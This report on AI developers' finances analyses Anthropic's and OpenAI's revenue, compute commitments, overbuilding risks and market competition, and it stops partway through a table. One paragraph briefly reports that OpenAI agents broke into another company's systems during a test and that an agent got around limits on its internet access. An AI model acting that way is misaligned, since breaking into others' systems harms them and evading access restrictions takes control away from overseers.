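OpenAI has released selected revenue figures but no comparable financial statements. Its projections are unaudited and come from leaked investor documents, which the Wall Street Journal published in spring 2026 and AI Central's *Race to a Trillion* summarises. In them, OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on compute and lose $85 billion in 2028, and to have no positive cash flow until after 2030.

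AI Central calls the $121 billion compute spending but compares it with Anthropic's projected training costs, which suggests that it refers to compute for research. If it is all research, the rest of OpenAI's business would bring in $36 billion more than it cost in 2028, enough to pay for about 30 percent of the research. The generational profit model predicts an overall loss like this for a firm whose training costs are still rising fast. But a firm whose models never earned back their cost could report the same loss, so the projection does little to show which kind of firm OpenAI is.

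Projections like these also go out of date quickly. The same documents projected that Anthropic would become profitable in 2028 or 2029 and that its training costs would peak at around $30 billion. It made its first operating profit within months, although it did not stay profitable. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic is already spending $39 billion a year on compute. If two-thirds of that goes to research, its research compute costs about $26 billion a year, close to the projected peak two years early. OpenAI's forecast could be just as wrong, in either direction.

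The two firms' revenues are also difficult to compare, because the firms account differently for sales through partners. Suppose a customer buys $100 of access to a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense for certain sales of this kind, whereas OpenAI records $80 of revenue for certain partner sales. Both methods follow accepted accounting rules and give the same profit. Anthropic's method makes its revenue look larger and, if serving the customer costs $15, raises the gross margin from 81 to 85 percent, because the $20 counts as a marketing expense.

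Partner fees and marketing together took about 19 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so recording partner sales OpenAI's way would have lowered that revenue by less than a fifth. OpenAI's figures are less certain. Financial Express cites an October Reuters report, based on one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was pitching investors on annualised revenue of $50 billion and expected $70 billion by the end of the year.

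### What one slower quarter can show

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 percent in the third. The increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, First Read* that this was the first time the dollar increase had fallen from one quarter to the next.

Growth of 47 percent a quarter is still very fast. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* calculates that Anthropic would bring in about $200 billion over the next four quarters at that rate. But growth could keep slowing, and the table shows how much difference that would make. In the last case, each quarter's growth rate is about a third of the one before, as it was in the third quarter. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

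| What continues | Fourth quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2027 | Total over four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 47 percent a quarter | 24.9 | 78.6 | 194 |
| An extra $5.4 billion each quarter | 22.4 | 38.6 | 122 |
| The decline in the growth rate | 19.5 | 20.9 | 82 |

If the growth rate keeps falling this way, Anthropic's revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year, far too little to justify its long-term commitments to buy compute. If revenue instead grew 47 percent a quarter, Anthropic would need to buy more compute or earn more from each dollar spent on it. At the third quarter's rate of $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due over the next year would support only about $120 billion of revenue.

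One quarter isn't enough to tell which of these is closest, because Anthropic's growth has been uneven. The nine-month and full-year figures imply that revenue grew by 48 percent in the last quarter of 2025, almost exactly the rate that now looks like a slowdown. That wasn't the start of a plateau, since revenue grew by 132 percent in the following quarter.

Several temporary causes could also have held growth back. Anthropic says it had more demand than compute, in which case supply may have limited growth. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million; without them, growth would have been 52 percent. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind rivals' for practical use, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. A few large customers can also affect total revenue. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi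 and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue over nine months, and that many customers could cut their spending at any time.

But Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, is nearing saturation. If so, more compute and better models would do less to restore growth, and the supply shortage would soon end.

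The only later evidence, an outside estimate from Sacra, suggests that growth is still slowing. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, an increase of 23 percent in about three months. At that pace, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $21 billion, which is 22 percent above the third quarter's and between the two slower cases in the table. Anthropic's November amendment gave no October revenue figure to check the estimate against.

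## Why spending on compute cannot keep multiplying, and what happens if firms overbuild

Anthropic's slower third quarter may be temporary. Even so, the industry's spending on compute has to slow eventually, because if it doubled or tripled every year, it would exceed world economic output within a decade.

### The ceiling set by world output

The midpoint of the four largest spenders' plans for 2026, as Fitzgerald adds them up, is $730 billion. The International Monetary Fund expects world output of $126.3 trillion this year, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). That is 173 times as much. If spending multiplies by *s* each year and world output by *y*, spending catches up with output after

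*n* = ln(173) / (ln *s* − ln *y*) years

The table gives *n* for three rates of spending growth. The middle column uses the IMF's forecast to 2031, in which output rises by about 4.6 percent a year in current dollars. The last column uses 20 percent, the top of the range that Amodei considers possible with AI.

| Yearly growth in spending | Output stays at its 2026 level | Output grows 4.6 percent a year | Output grows 20 percent a year |
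|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.7 years | 4.9 years | 5.6 years |
| 2.1-fold | 6.9 years | 7.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.6-fold | 11.0 years | 12.1 years | 17.9 years |

If compute tripled every year and chips got no cheaper, spending would triple every year too. The 2.1-fold rate also assumes that compute triples, but that chips provide 43 percent more compute per dollar each year, which is between the long-run and recent rates that Epoch AI gives. In the top row, if the economy grew at 20 percent a year, spending would reach its ceiling less than one year later. Only much faster growth, if AI could cause it, would raise the ceiling enough to matter.

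The practical ceiling on AI spending is lower than total world output, because people also need food and housing. Investment of every kind takes roughly a quarter of world output, and AI spending that tripled every year would reach that level in about three and a half years.

Capital spending is already growing more slowly than in the top two rows. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators will spend $1,163 billion in 2027, about 1.6 times this year's figure for the four firms. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, plans to increase its spending faster, from $88.1 billion this year to $278 billion next year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

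Amodei did the same sum in gigawatts of electrical power, the industry's measure of data-centre capacity. He told Patel in February 2026 that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts that year and that the figure was tripling annually, which would give about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, the 2029 capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, or 2 to 3 percent of world output. After three more triplings the cost would be between half and three-quarters of world output, and after a fourth it would exceed world output.

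### Limits that could bind sooner

Electricity is one limit. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Amodei's 300 gigawatts for 2029 alone would use almost three times that if they ran around the clock. Connecting to the grid also takes time. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay power connections. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The difficulty of getting power on the ground is one reason for proposals to put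 data centres in orbit.

Chips and memory are also in short supply. Hock Tan, the chief executive of the chip designer Broadcom, said in October that the memory shortage might end within a year, and the shortage of wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, by 2028 or 2029. 聯合新聞網's *英特爾與博通執行長示警 融資恐成AI發展最大瓶頸* also reports that he expects demand for computing infrastructure to exceed supply until 2029 or 2030. Broadcom sells this equipment, so Tan has an interest in that forecast. Some investors already fear a glut of memory chips by 2029.

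Tan thought capital would be the biggest constraint, and the accounts of the largest spenders support him. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $496.7 billion on buildings and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), and took in $498 billion of cash from their operations. In the same period a year earlier, they had $144.3 billion of operating cash left over after this spending. Since then, their investment has grown by 93 percent and their operating cash by 24 percent. Investment now uses nearly all of that cash, so it can keep growing faster than the cash only if they draw on their savings or raise money from outside.

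They have begun to borrow. LaC News24 counts $218 billion of bonds issued in nine months by those four firms and Oracle, and Bank of America expects the operators to spend $163 billion more next year than they take in. World capital markets could lend far more than that. How much they will lend depends on what lenders believe about AI's returns, so this limit can tighten or disappear within weeks, unlike a shortage of wafers.

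Firms may also find that more training compute isn't worth the price. When Patel pressed Amodei to buy more, Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring substantially more gains than $300 billion. He assumes returns are logarithmic, so the extra $700 billion would bring about half the improvement of a tenfold increase. Patel replied that it would matter if a competitor were buying a trillion. A firm can therefore have reason to keep spending even when the returns are poor for the industry as a whole.

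Finally, developers might slow down deliberately. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks last summer, after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It announced a broader pause in September, when an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. That month Amodei called for the industry to coordinate on the speed of development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed. But Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

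A short pause in training delays new models but has little effect on spending. Anthropic's payments over the next year average about $2.7 billion every two weeks, and most of its contracts require it to keep paying even if it stops training. A coordinated slowdown over several years could reduce future orders. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably invest a combined $1 trillion in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing'" of the market.

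### Spending, compute and capability can level off at different times

If spending on compute stops growing, the stock of working chips can still grow for years, and how much it grows depends on how long chips last. Google's parent company, Alphabet, assumes that its servers last about six years. Suppose all the industry's chips last that long, and its spending has been doubling every year but then stays flat. When spending levels off, the stock equals only about two years of purchases at the new rate, because earlier purchases were so much smaller. Five years later, it equals six years of purchases, so it has tripled without any increase in spending or improvement in chips.

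Better chips add to this. If a dollar buys 30 percent more computing every year, the total stock of computing grows nearly eightfold over the same five years, then by 30 percent a year as new chips replace old ones. Firms would need enough electricity to run all the chips in use.

Capability could rise for longer still. With logarithmic returns, an eightfold increase in compute from better hardware over five years gives about nine-tenths of the gain from a tenfold increase. During the scale-up, compute triples every year, so it grows 243-fold in five years and gives 2.4 times the gain from a tenfold increase. Better hardware alone would keep improving the models at a little over a third of that pace.

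Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same chips. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware. Part of that was a lower price, so the efficiency gain was smaller. Meta told investors that it expected to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Even if Meta achieves only part of that, the gain would matter on a flat budget, because halving the computing needed for each task has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. But developers need compute to find such improvements, so algorithmic progress might slow too unless AI can take over more of the research.

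### Buying compute before the demand is known

Developers commit to compute a year or two before they know the demand for it, and Amodei used Anthropic's growth to show Patel the danger of ordering too much. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing roughly tenfold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei said he could in principle order $1 trillion a year of compute to match, but if revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach only $250 billion by the end of 2027.

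Patel answered that he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real country of geniuses, since they could start their own companies if no customer hired them. Amodei returned to the risk that the geniuses would arrive a year late.

A simple rule shows how cautious a firm should be. Suppose a dollar of compute brings in *p* dollars of revenue if customers want it, and nothing if they don't. Another dollar of compute is worth buying only if

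*p* × (probability that demand is high enough to use it) > 1

Anthropic earned $1.72 per dollar of compute in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it should buy more compute only if the probability that customers will need it is above 58 percent, which means buying slightly less than its median forecast calls for. If other costs take a third of revenue, about $1.15 is left per dollar of compute, and the firm needs to be 87 percent sure. This rule is too strict in one respect, because a developer can use spare capacity for research, although that research won't bring in revenue in time to pay this year's compute bill.

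Anthropic's recent accounts fit Amodei's point that firms profit when they underestimate demand. In early 2025 the company earned only $0.40 in revenue per dollar of compute. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic connects the rise since then with having bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Demand then grew faster than that capacity. Some of Anthropic's recent profitability therefore comes from having underestimated its own growth, which it is unlikely to do again now that it has ordered so much more capacity.

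### Anthropic's commitments under three outcomes

Anthropic cannot easily get out of its $895.4 billion in commitments. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reproduces a breakdown, seen by Reuters, of an earlier total of $518 billion. About 80 percent of that total either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. That share included $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $161.2 billion in equipment leases connected with Broadcom. If Anthropic uses less of Google's capacity than it promised to, it has to pay the difference. Its agreement with SpaceX is much looser. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), so Anthropic could also lose that capacity when it needs it.

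If demand disappoints, the consequences depend on when the payments fall due. Anthropic expects to make some of them before 2031 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, but those dates are too vague to calculate the amount due each year. The example below uses the disclosed $70 billion for the first year and spreads the rest evenly over the following eight years, at $103 billion a year. That happens to match Tom's Hardware's estimate of the annual cost of the five largest deals once the suppliers have delivered everything.

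The example also assumes that other costs take a third of revenue, as they did in the third quarter excluding the donation charge, and that each dollar of compute can support $1.72 of revenue. In the "as planned" case, customers use all the capacity. In the second case, revenue reaches each level a year later than planned. In the third, revenue levels off at $84 billion a year, as it would if the third quarter's slowdown continued. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

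| Outcome | Revenue in years 1, 2 and 3 | Cash result in years 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 120, 177, 177 | +10, +15, +15 |
| A year late | 68, 120, 177 | −25, −23, +15 |
| Levels off | 84, 84, 84 | −14, −47, −47 |

Anthropic could survive the delay. It would lose $48 billion over two years, but it already held $131 billion and, according to The Tech Portal, raised another $107.3 billion in November. If revenue levelled off, those funds would run out late in the sixth year, with three years of payments left. If Anthropic could cancel a fifth of the later payments, the money would just about last.

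Whether Anthropic can cover the later payments depends as much on their schedule as on its revenue. If the payments were spread evenly to 2045, they would come to only about $46 billion a year, which Anthropic could cover even if its revenue stayed at $84 billion. But the cost of the five largest deals makes an even schedule unlikely.

A one-year delay does less harm here than in Amodei's warning because the planned growth is slower. If a firm buys compute for tenfold growth and the growth comes a year late, it has a tenth of the revenue it planned for, compared with two-thirds if it buys for 50 percent growth. Because Anthropic was cautious in early 2026 and later raised money, it can afford to be wrong about when demand will arrive, but it is less protected if the demand never comes.

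Some of Anthropic's financing would also become more expensive if its revenue fell short. Anthropic can pay some of its lease bills by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). The notes carry 9 percent interest, which rises to 13 percent if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. Broadcom could then convert the notes into shares at 15 percent below the market price.

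Suppliers can lose money on these contracts if their customers cannot pay, although a venture investor quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) calls them the biggest guaranteed winners. In a $63 billion deal announced in October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom has to make up the difference, which could cost it about $43 billion. Finding another company to lease the equipment would be difficult because much of it consists of Google-designed chips, which fewer customers can use than Nvidia's. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that guarantees like this may protect individual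 lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

### Railways in the 1840s and fibre in the 1990s

Britain's railway boom shows how commitments can keep construction going after investors have changed their minds. In 1846, Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of line. Investors typically bought railway shares for a small deposit and took on a legal duty to pay the rest when the company called for it. Share prices peaked in 1845, but construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it reached about £44 million, or around 7 percent of national income. By 1850, railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. By comparison, the four largest AI spenders plan to spend an amount equal to a little over 2 percent of American output in 2026, and part of that money goes abroad.

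Companies never built about a third of the railways that Parliament authorised between 1844 and 1846, but they did build roughly 6,200 miles, equal to more than half the length of Britain's network today. Passenger journeys more than quadrupled between 1850 and 1870, so the country got good use out of its railways even though many of their investors lost money.

The fibre boom of the 1990s involved a mistake about demand much like the one Amodei fears. American telecoms companies invested more than $500 billion in the five years after Congress deregulated the industry in 1996, much of it borrowed. Executives often repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but the mathematicians Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic almost 2,000-fold, whereas doubling annually multiplies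 it eightfold. Even though demand was growing very fast, a company that built for the higher rate would have had about 250 times the capacity it needed after three years.

Telecoms companies lost about $2 trillion of market value in the crash, and several large ones, including Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt. In the early 2000s, the industry was using less than 5 percent of the fibre it had laid. Other companies later bought unused cables cheaply, and some of those cables now carry video and cloud services.

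Unused AI chips would lose their value faster than railway lines or glass fibre, which can remain usable for decades until demand catches up. A server that lasts six years has lost half its life after three. If chips improve by 30 percent a year, new ones would by then do the same work for less than half the price. The buildings and power connections would last longer, and they accounted for about 35 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An AI bust would therefore leave less of lasting use per dollar than the railway or fibre busts did, though a few years of very cheap computing could still help whoever bought the chips.

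### The fall in AI shares in October 2026

Investors began to worry about overbuilding well before any large AI developer missed a payment. American technology shares peaked on 6 October 2026. In mid-October, twenty of the most valuable AI and chip companies lost more than $1 trillion in value within a week, according to a CNBC report relayed by Reporter.gr. At the end of the month, the results of the four big spenders set off another fall. The four lost nearly $900 billion in market value, over half of it from Alphabet, according to Finance.ua. Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Enters Correction as Megacap Results Amplify AI Fears* (2026) reports that by 2 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies mostly in technology, was more than 10 percent below its peak.

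The October fall in the index is weak evidence that AI firms have overbuilt. Data centre costs were only part of the reason. Interest rates were also rising, and Google's search advertising had done worse than investors expected. The index was still up 11 percent for the year and had already had two similar falls.

Finance can quickly become harder to get. AI Central (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion, at a lower valuation. Blackstone told investors to expect a credit rating for Anthropic of double-B or above, according to National Herald's *Nasdaq slides as tech earnings deepen doubts over AI spending returns*. A double-B rating is below investment grade, so it would raise the company's borrowing costs. But the biggest spenders kept their plans, and Amazon said it would invest "meaningfully more" in 2027. On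 18 November, Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had set eight days earlier.

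## What competition would leave of AI firms' profits

Once training budgets stop multiplying, an AI developer's profit depends mainly on how far above the cost of serving customers it can set its prices before rivals undercut it. Amodei told Patel that AI firms would keep reasonable margins because there would be so few of them. Patel thought the margins came from having the best model and would disappear once other firms caught up.

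### A few firms choosing how much to sell

Amodei based his answer on the Cournot equilibrium. In Cournot's model, a few firms sell the same product, and each decides how much capacity to bring to market. The price settles at the level where all of it sells. A firm that adds capacity sells more but lowers the price of everything it sells, so it stops adding before the price falls to cost.

Let *p* be the price, *c* the cost of serving one more unit, *q* the firm's sales and *Q* the industry's sales. The price elasticity of demand, *ε*, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. A firm's profit is highest when one more unit adds as much revenue as it costs:

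*p* + *q* · d*p*/d*Q* = *c*

Rearranging gives

(*p* − *c*)/*p* = (*q*/*Q*)/*ε*

The left side is the gross margin, so a firm's margin equals its market share divided by the elasticity. If *n* firms are the same size, each has a share of 1/*n* and a margin of 1/(*nε*).

With three firms and an elasticity of 1.5, the margin is 1/4.5, or about 22 percent. With ten firms it is 1/15, or just under 7 percent. If a unit costs $1 to serve, customers pay $1.29 with three firms and $1.07 with ten.

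Amodei is therefore right that three firms need not end up with zero margins, but the margins in Cournot's model are lower than his argument needs. His examples have gross margins of 67 and 75 percent, and three firms could keep even the lower of these only if the elasticity of demand were as low as 0.5. At a margin of 22 percent, a firm makes a profit only if research takes less than 22 percent of its compute, far below the 50 percent he used as a placeholder.

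Estimates of the elasticity are still rough. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) puts it just above one in the short run, which would give three firms a margin of slightly under a third. Customers usually respond more to prices over several years, because they have time to build products around cheaper AI, so the long-run margin is probably lower.

*State of AI* (2026) gives a much smaller figure. It covers OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, and finds that a 10 percent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. In Cournot's formula, that would give three firms a margin of several hundred percent, which is impossible. But the figure comes from comparing different models at different prices, and the expensive ones are often better, so it doesn't measure how much total usage would rise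 if every developer cut its prices.

### Identical products sold on price

Suppose instead that two firms sell identical models and each has enough compute to serve every customer. If one charges $1.29 for something that costs $1 to provide, the other can charge $1.28 and take the whole market. The undercutting stops only at $1, where the margin is zero and neither firm recovers any of its training costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

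Which of the two models applies depends on capacity. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in a 1983 paper that firms that first commit to capacity and then compete on price can reach Cournot's result. A firm gains little by undercutting a rival if it lacks the capacity to serve the rival's customers. AI developers commit to compute a year or two ahead, which supports Amodei's choice of model.

But an AI firm can move chips from research to serving customers. If half its compute goes to research, it could roughly double its sales without buying more chips, though it would have little compute left to develop its next model. And if the industry has overbuilt, every firm has spare chips to serve its rivals' customers, and prices could fall close to the cost of running the models.

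*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compares companies that host open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. Hosts of the same model differed in price, speed, reliability and answer quality, and the more expensive hosts were consistently faster. Good hosting can therefore earn a margin, but that margin doesn't pay for the research that produced the model.

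### Why a bigger market may not bring more firms

Suppose three firms, the low end of Amodei's forecast, share a market worth $1 trillion a year, again with an elasticity of 1.5. Each earns a gross profit of $74 billion. If each has to spend $50 billion a year on research to stay competitive, it keeps $24 billion, or about 7 percent of its revenue, before other costs. If a fourth firm entered, each firm's gross profit would fall to about $43 billion and all four would lose money.

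If the market then quadrupled and research still cost $50 billion, it could support seven firms, with gross margins below 10 percent, so growth would reduce the leaders' advantage.

The economist John Sutton explained why growth doesn't do this in every industry. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), he separated costs set by technology, such as the smallest efficient factory, from costs that firms choose in order to beat their rivals, such as advertising and research. He called the second kind endogenous sunk costs, endogenous because competition determines their size and sunk because firms can't recover them. In a larger market, a better product brings in more revenue, so each firm has reason to spend more on improving it. Newcomers have to match that spending, so growth leads to bigger research budgets rather than more firms.

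One of Sutton's examples leads to a simple formula. Let *γ* be the percentage by which research spending has to rise to make a product worth 1 percent more to customers. If firms compete as Cournot described, and new ones enter until there is no profit left, the number of firms *N* satisfies

*N* + 1/*N* − 2 = *γ*/2

The formula does not include the size of the market. If ten times the research makes a model worth ten times as much, as Amodei says it has so far, *γ* is 1 and there is room for two firms. If it only doubles the model's value, there is room for three, and if it raises the value by only a quarter, there is room for seven. Diminishing returns to research would leave the AI industry less concentrated.

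Sutton's theory fits AI best if a better model attracts customers across most of the market. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton described a research-heavy industry where this doesn't happen. Makers of industrial flowmeters remain numerous because different uses need different kinds of meter. AI has some of the same variety. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model dominated across uses and that some applications needed far more intelligence than others. If customers keep using cheap or specialised models, only the market for the hardest work would be as concentrated as Sutton's theory implies.

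A concentrated industry need not be very profitable, either. In Sutton's example, firms spend all their gross profit on research. With three firms, that is about a third of revenue. Amodei also expects AI firms to push up one another's research budgets, but he thinks they will still make a profit.

### Patel's objection to a steady state

Patel argued that a developer's margin depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose a company saves $10 on a task by using the developer's model, and $8 by using an open-weight model that costs $1 to run. It will pay at most $3 for the developer's model, which is the $1 cost of running the open-weight model plus the $2 of extra savings. If the open-weight model improves until it also saves $10, the company will pay at most $1 for the developer's model. Patel concluded that AI firms would have to keep making progress forever to stay profitable. Amodei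 disagreed, and pointed to other industries where a few firms earn steady profits.

Competition could hurt AI firms' profits even if progress only slowed. Open-weight models lag closed ones by only about four months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The slower closed models improve, the less extra capability that lead gives them. If flat budgets slowed progress to a third of its present pace, their advantage in capability would shrink to a third of its present size, even if their lead stayed at four months.

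Distillation helps followers stay close to the leading AI firms. A follower sends a frontier model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. In *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, thomaaaskirk argues that distillation costs a fraction of what a new frontier model costs and would push prices down to the cost of inference if progress slowed, but gives no measurements.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published results on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, in its 2025 paper on R1, a model that reasons step by step. A much smaller model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and reward instead, it solved only 47 percent. Distillation worked well on this test, but DeepSeek was copying its own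 model and could generate as many answers as it wanted.

To distill a model, rivals have to collect its answers from outside the company that built it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is correct, those developers considered Claude's answers worth considerable effort. But we can't tell from this how much longer the four-month lag would be without distillation.

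Prices also suggest that a lead is worth most when it is new. *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite* describes a September 2026 Epoch AI report on the price of reaching a given benchmark score. That price falls by about 47 percent a quarter on average, with the decline starting at 66 percent just after a model first reaches the score and later slowing to 32 percent. If prices fell by 47 percent a quarter and serving costs did not change, a firm with a gross margin of 85 percent would lose all of it in three quarters. Serving costs have been falling too, so real margins last longer.

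Developers have avoided much of this decline by selling better models. Bay Area Science's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, the abstract of a talk on research by Demirer and colleagues, reports that the average price customers paid stayed fairly flat even as the price per unit of intelligence fell. That would happen if customers kept moving to more capable models. In a steady state there would be no better model to move to, so Patel's objection describes a real danger to developers' current business.

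Patel added that AI research depends heavily on raw intelligence, which advanced AI would make abundant, and that algorithmic advances already spread unusually quickly. Amodei accepted that AI that can build AI could remove these barriers, but he thought this would commoditise the whole economy, not just AI.

### Entry costs, differentiation and the cloud

Amodei's main reply to Patel was that entry is expensive. A challenger with $100 billion would also need skills that the existing firms took years to develop, and its arrival would lower the profits it hoped to share. This is a good reason to expect few new frontier developers, but the existing ones could still cut prices.

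MBI Deep Dives' *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers* warns that better-funded rivals could accept a gross margin of, say, 30 percent on inference and force Anthropic to do the same. At that margin, a firm that used half its compute for research would have a loss equal to 29 percent of its compute bill. Google can pay for a price war from its other businesses, whereas Anthropic would have to draw on the money it has raised.

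Amodei also argued that models differ more than cloud services do. Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different kinds of programming. Research on the market's early years partly supports him. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that many apps used several models at once and that some new models mainly attracted new users instead of taking them from rivals. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of equal measured intelligence. Yet their share of tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge for, stayed below 30 percent, according to a passage quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Customers were evidently paying for something the intelligence scores didn't measure.

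That gap in usage has since closed on some platforms. At Vercel, which routes developers' requests to different models, open-weight models processed 13 percent of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August, Hürriyet Daily News reports. In one week of October, Chinese models took about 48 percent of requests on OpenRouter, compared with 40.3 percent for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, while Anthropic charged $4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Both platforms make it easy to switch models, so the rest of the market is probably changing more slowly.

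Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent through Vercel. Customers seem to use cheap models for large volumes of simple work and pay more for valuable tasks. *State of AI* also found this division on OpenRouter. Differentiation could therefore protect margins on difficult work while simpler work becomes a commodity, but Anthropic's prospectus warns that differences between advanced models "may narrow".

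Competition has already affected prices. In March 2026, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* quoted a software executive who expected AI developers to raise prices because they were going public. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic spent the summer cutting them. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the changes:

- On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent.
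- On 22 September, it launched GPT-6 Sol at half the already discounted price of the previous Sol model.
- On the same day, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, which Woolf estimates costs 40 to 60 percent less to use than Opus 5.

Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is also cheaper to run, so these cuts don't prove that margins fell. List prices held up better for the most capable models. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both launched in September at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) had found earlier that prices fell exponentially for cheaper models but not for flagships. But Anthropic cut what it charges when Fable rereads earlier parts of a conversation by 75 percent. Rereading makes up nearly all the token cost of AI programming, so even this flagship became much cheaper for programmers.

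Amodei's last example was cloud computing, where three or four firms earn profits from services that he considers very similar. But a company that switches cloud providers may have to move its databases and rewrite software, which can take months. Woolf points out that a programmer can often switch AI models by changing a single setting.

The research firm PitchBook argues in an analyst note, *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, that Anthropic has a stronger hold on its customers than this suggests. Large companies have built Claude Code into their testing and compliance systems, and PitchBook expects these integrations to outlast any lead on benchmarks.

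Spending data so far point more to easy switching between AI suppliers than to lock-in. OpenRouter studied about 120,000 companies that use Anthropic or OpenAI models. Anthropic's share of their spending on the two suppliers fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*. Most of that spending came from AI startups, which can switch more easily than a bank can. In a survey described in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, 47 percent of American executives said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut down the next day. Such a company might still be able to change supplier over a few months to save money.

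Some customer loyalty could also go to cloud companies instead of AI firms. ITPro reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through its cloud partners. Those customers could switch to another model without leaving their cloud provider.

### Four industries that AI could come to resemble

Established industries differ widely in how much of their revenue goes to research and how much is left as profit. The table gives rounded figures for 2024 from company accounts and, for airlines, from the International Air Transport Association. Operating margins are calculated after deducting research and all other running costs, so they are not comparable with the gross margins in Cournot's formula.

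| Industry | Example | Research as a share of revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services | about 14 percent for Amazon as a whole, including some infrastructure | 37 percent |
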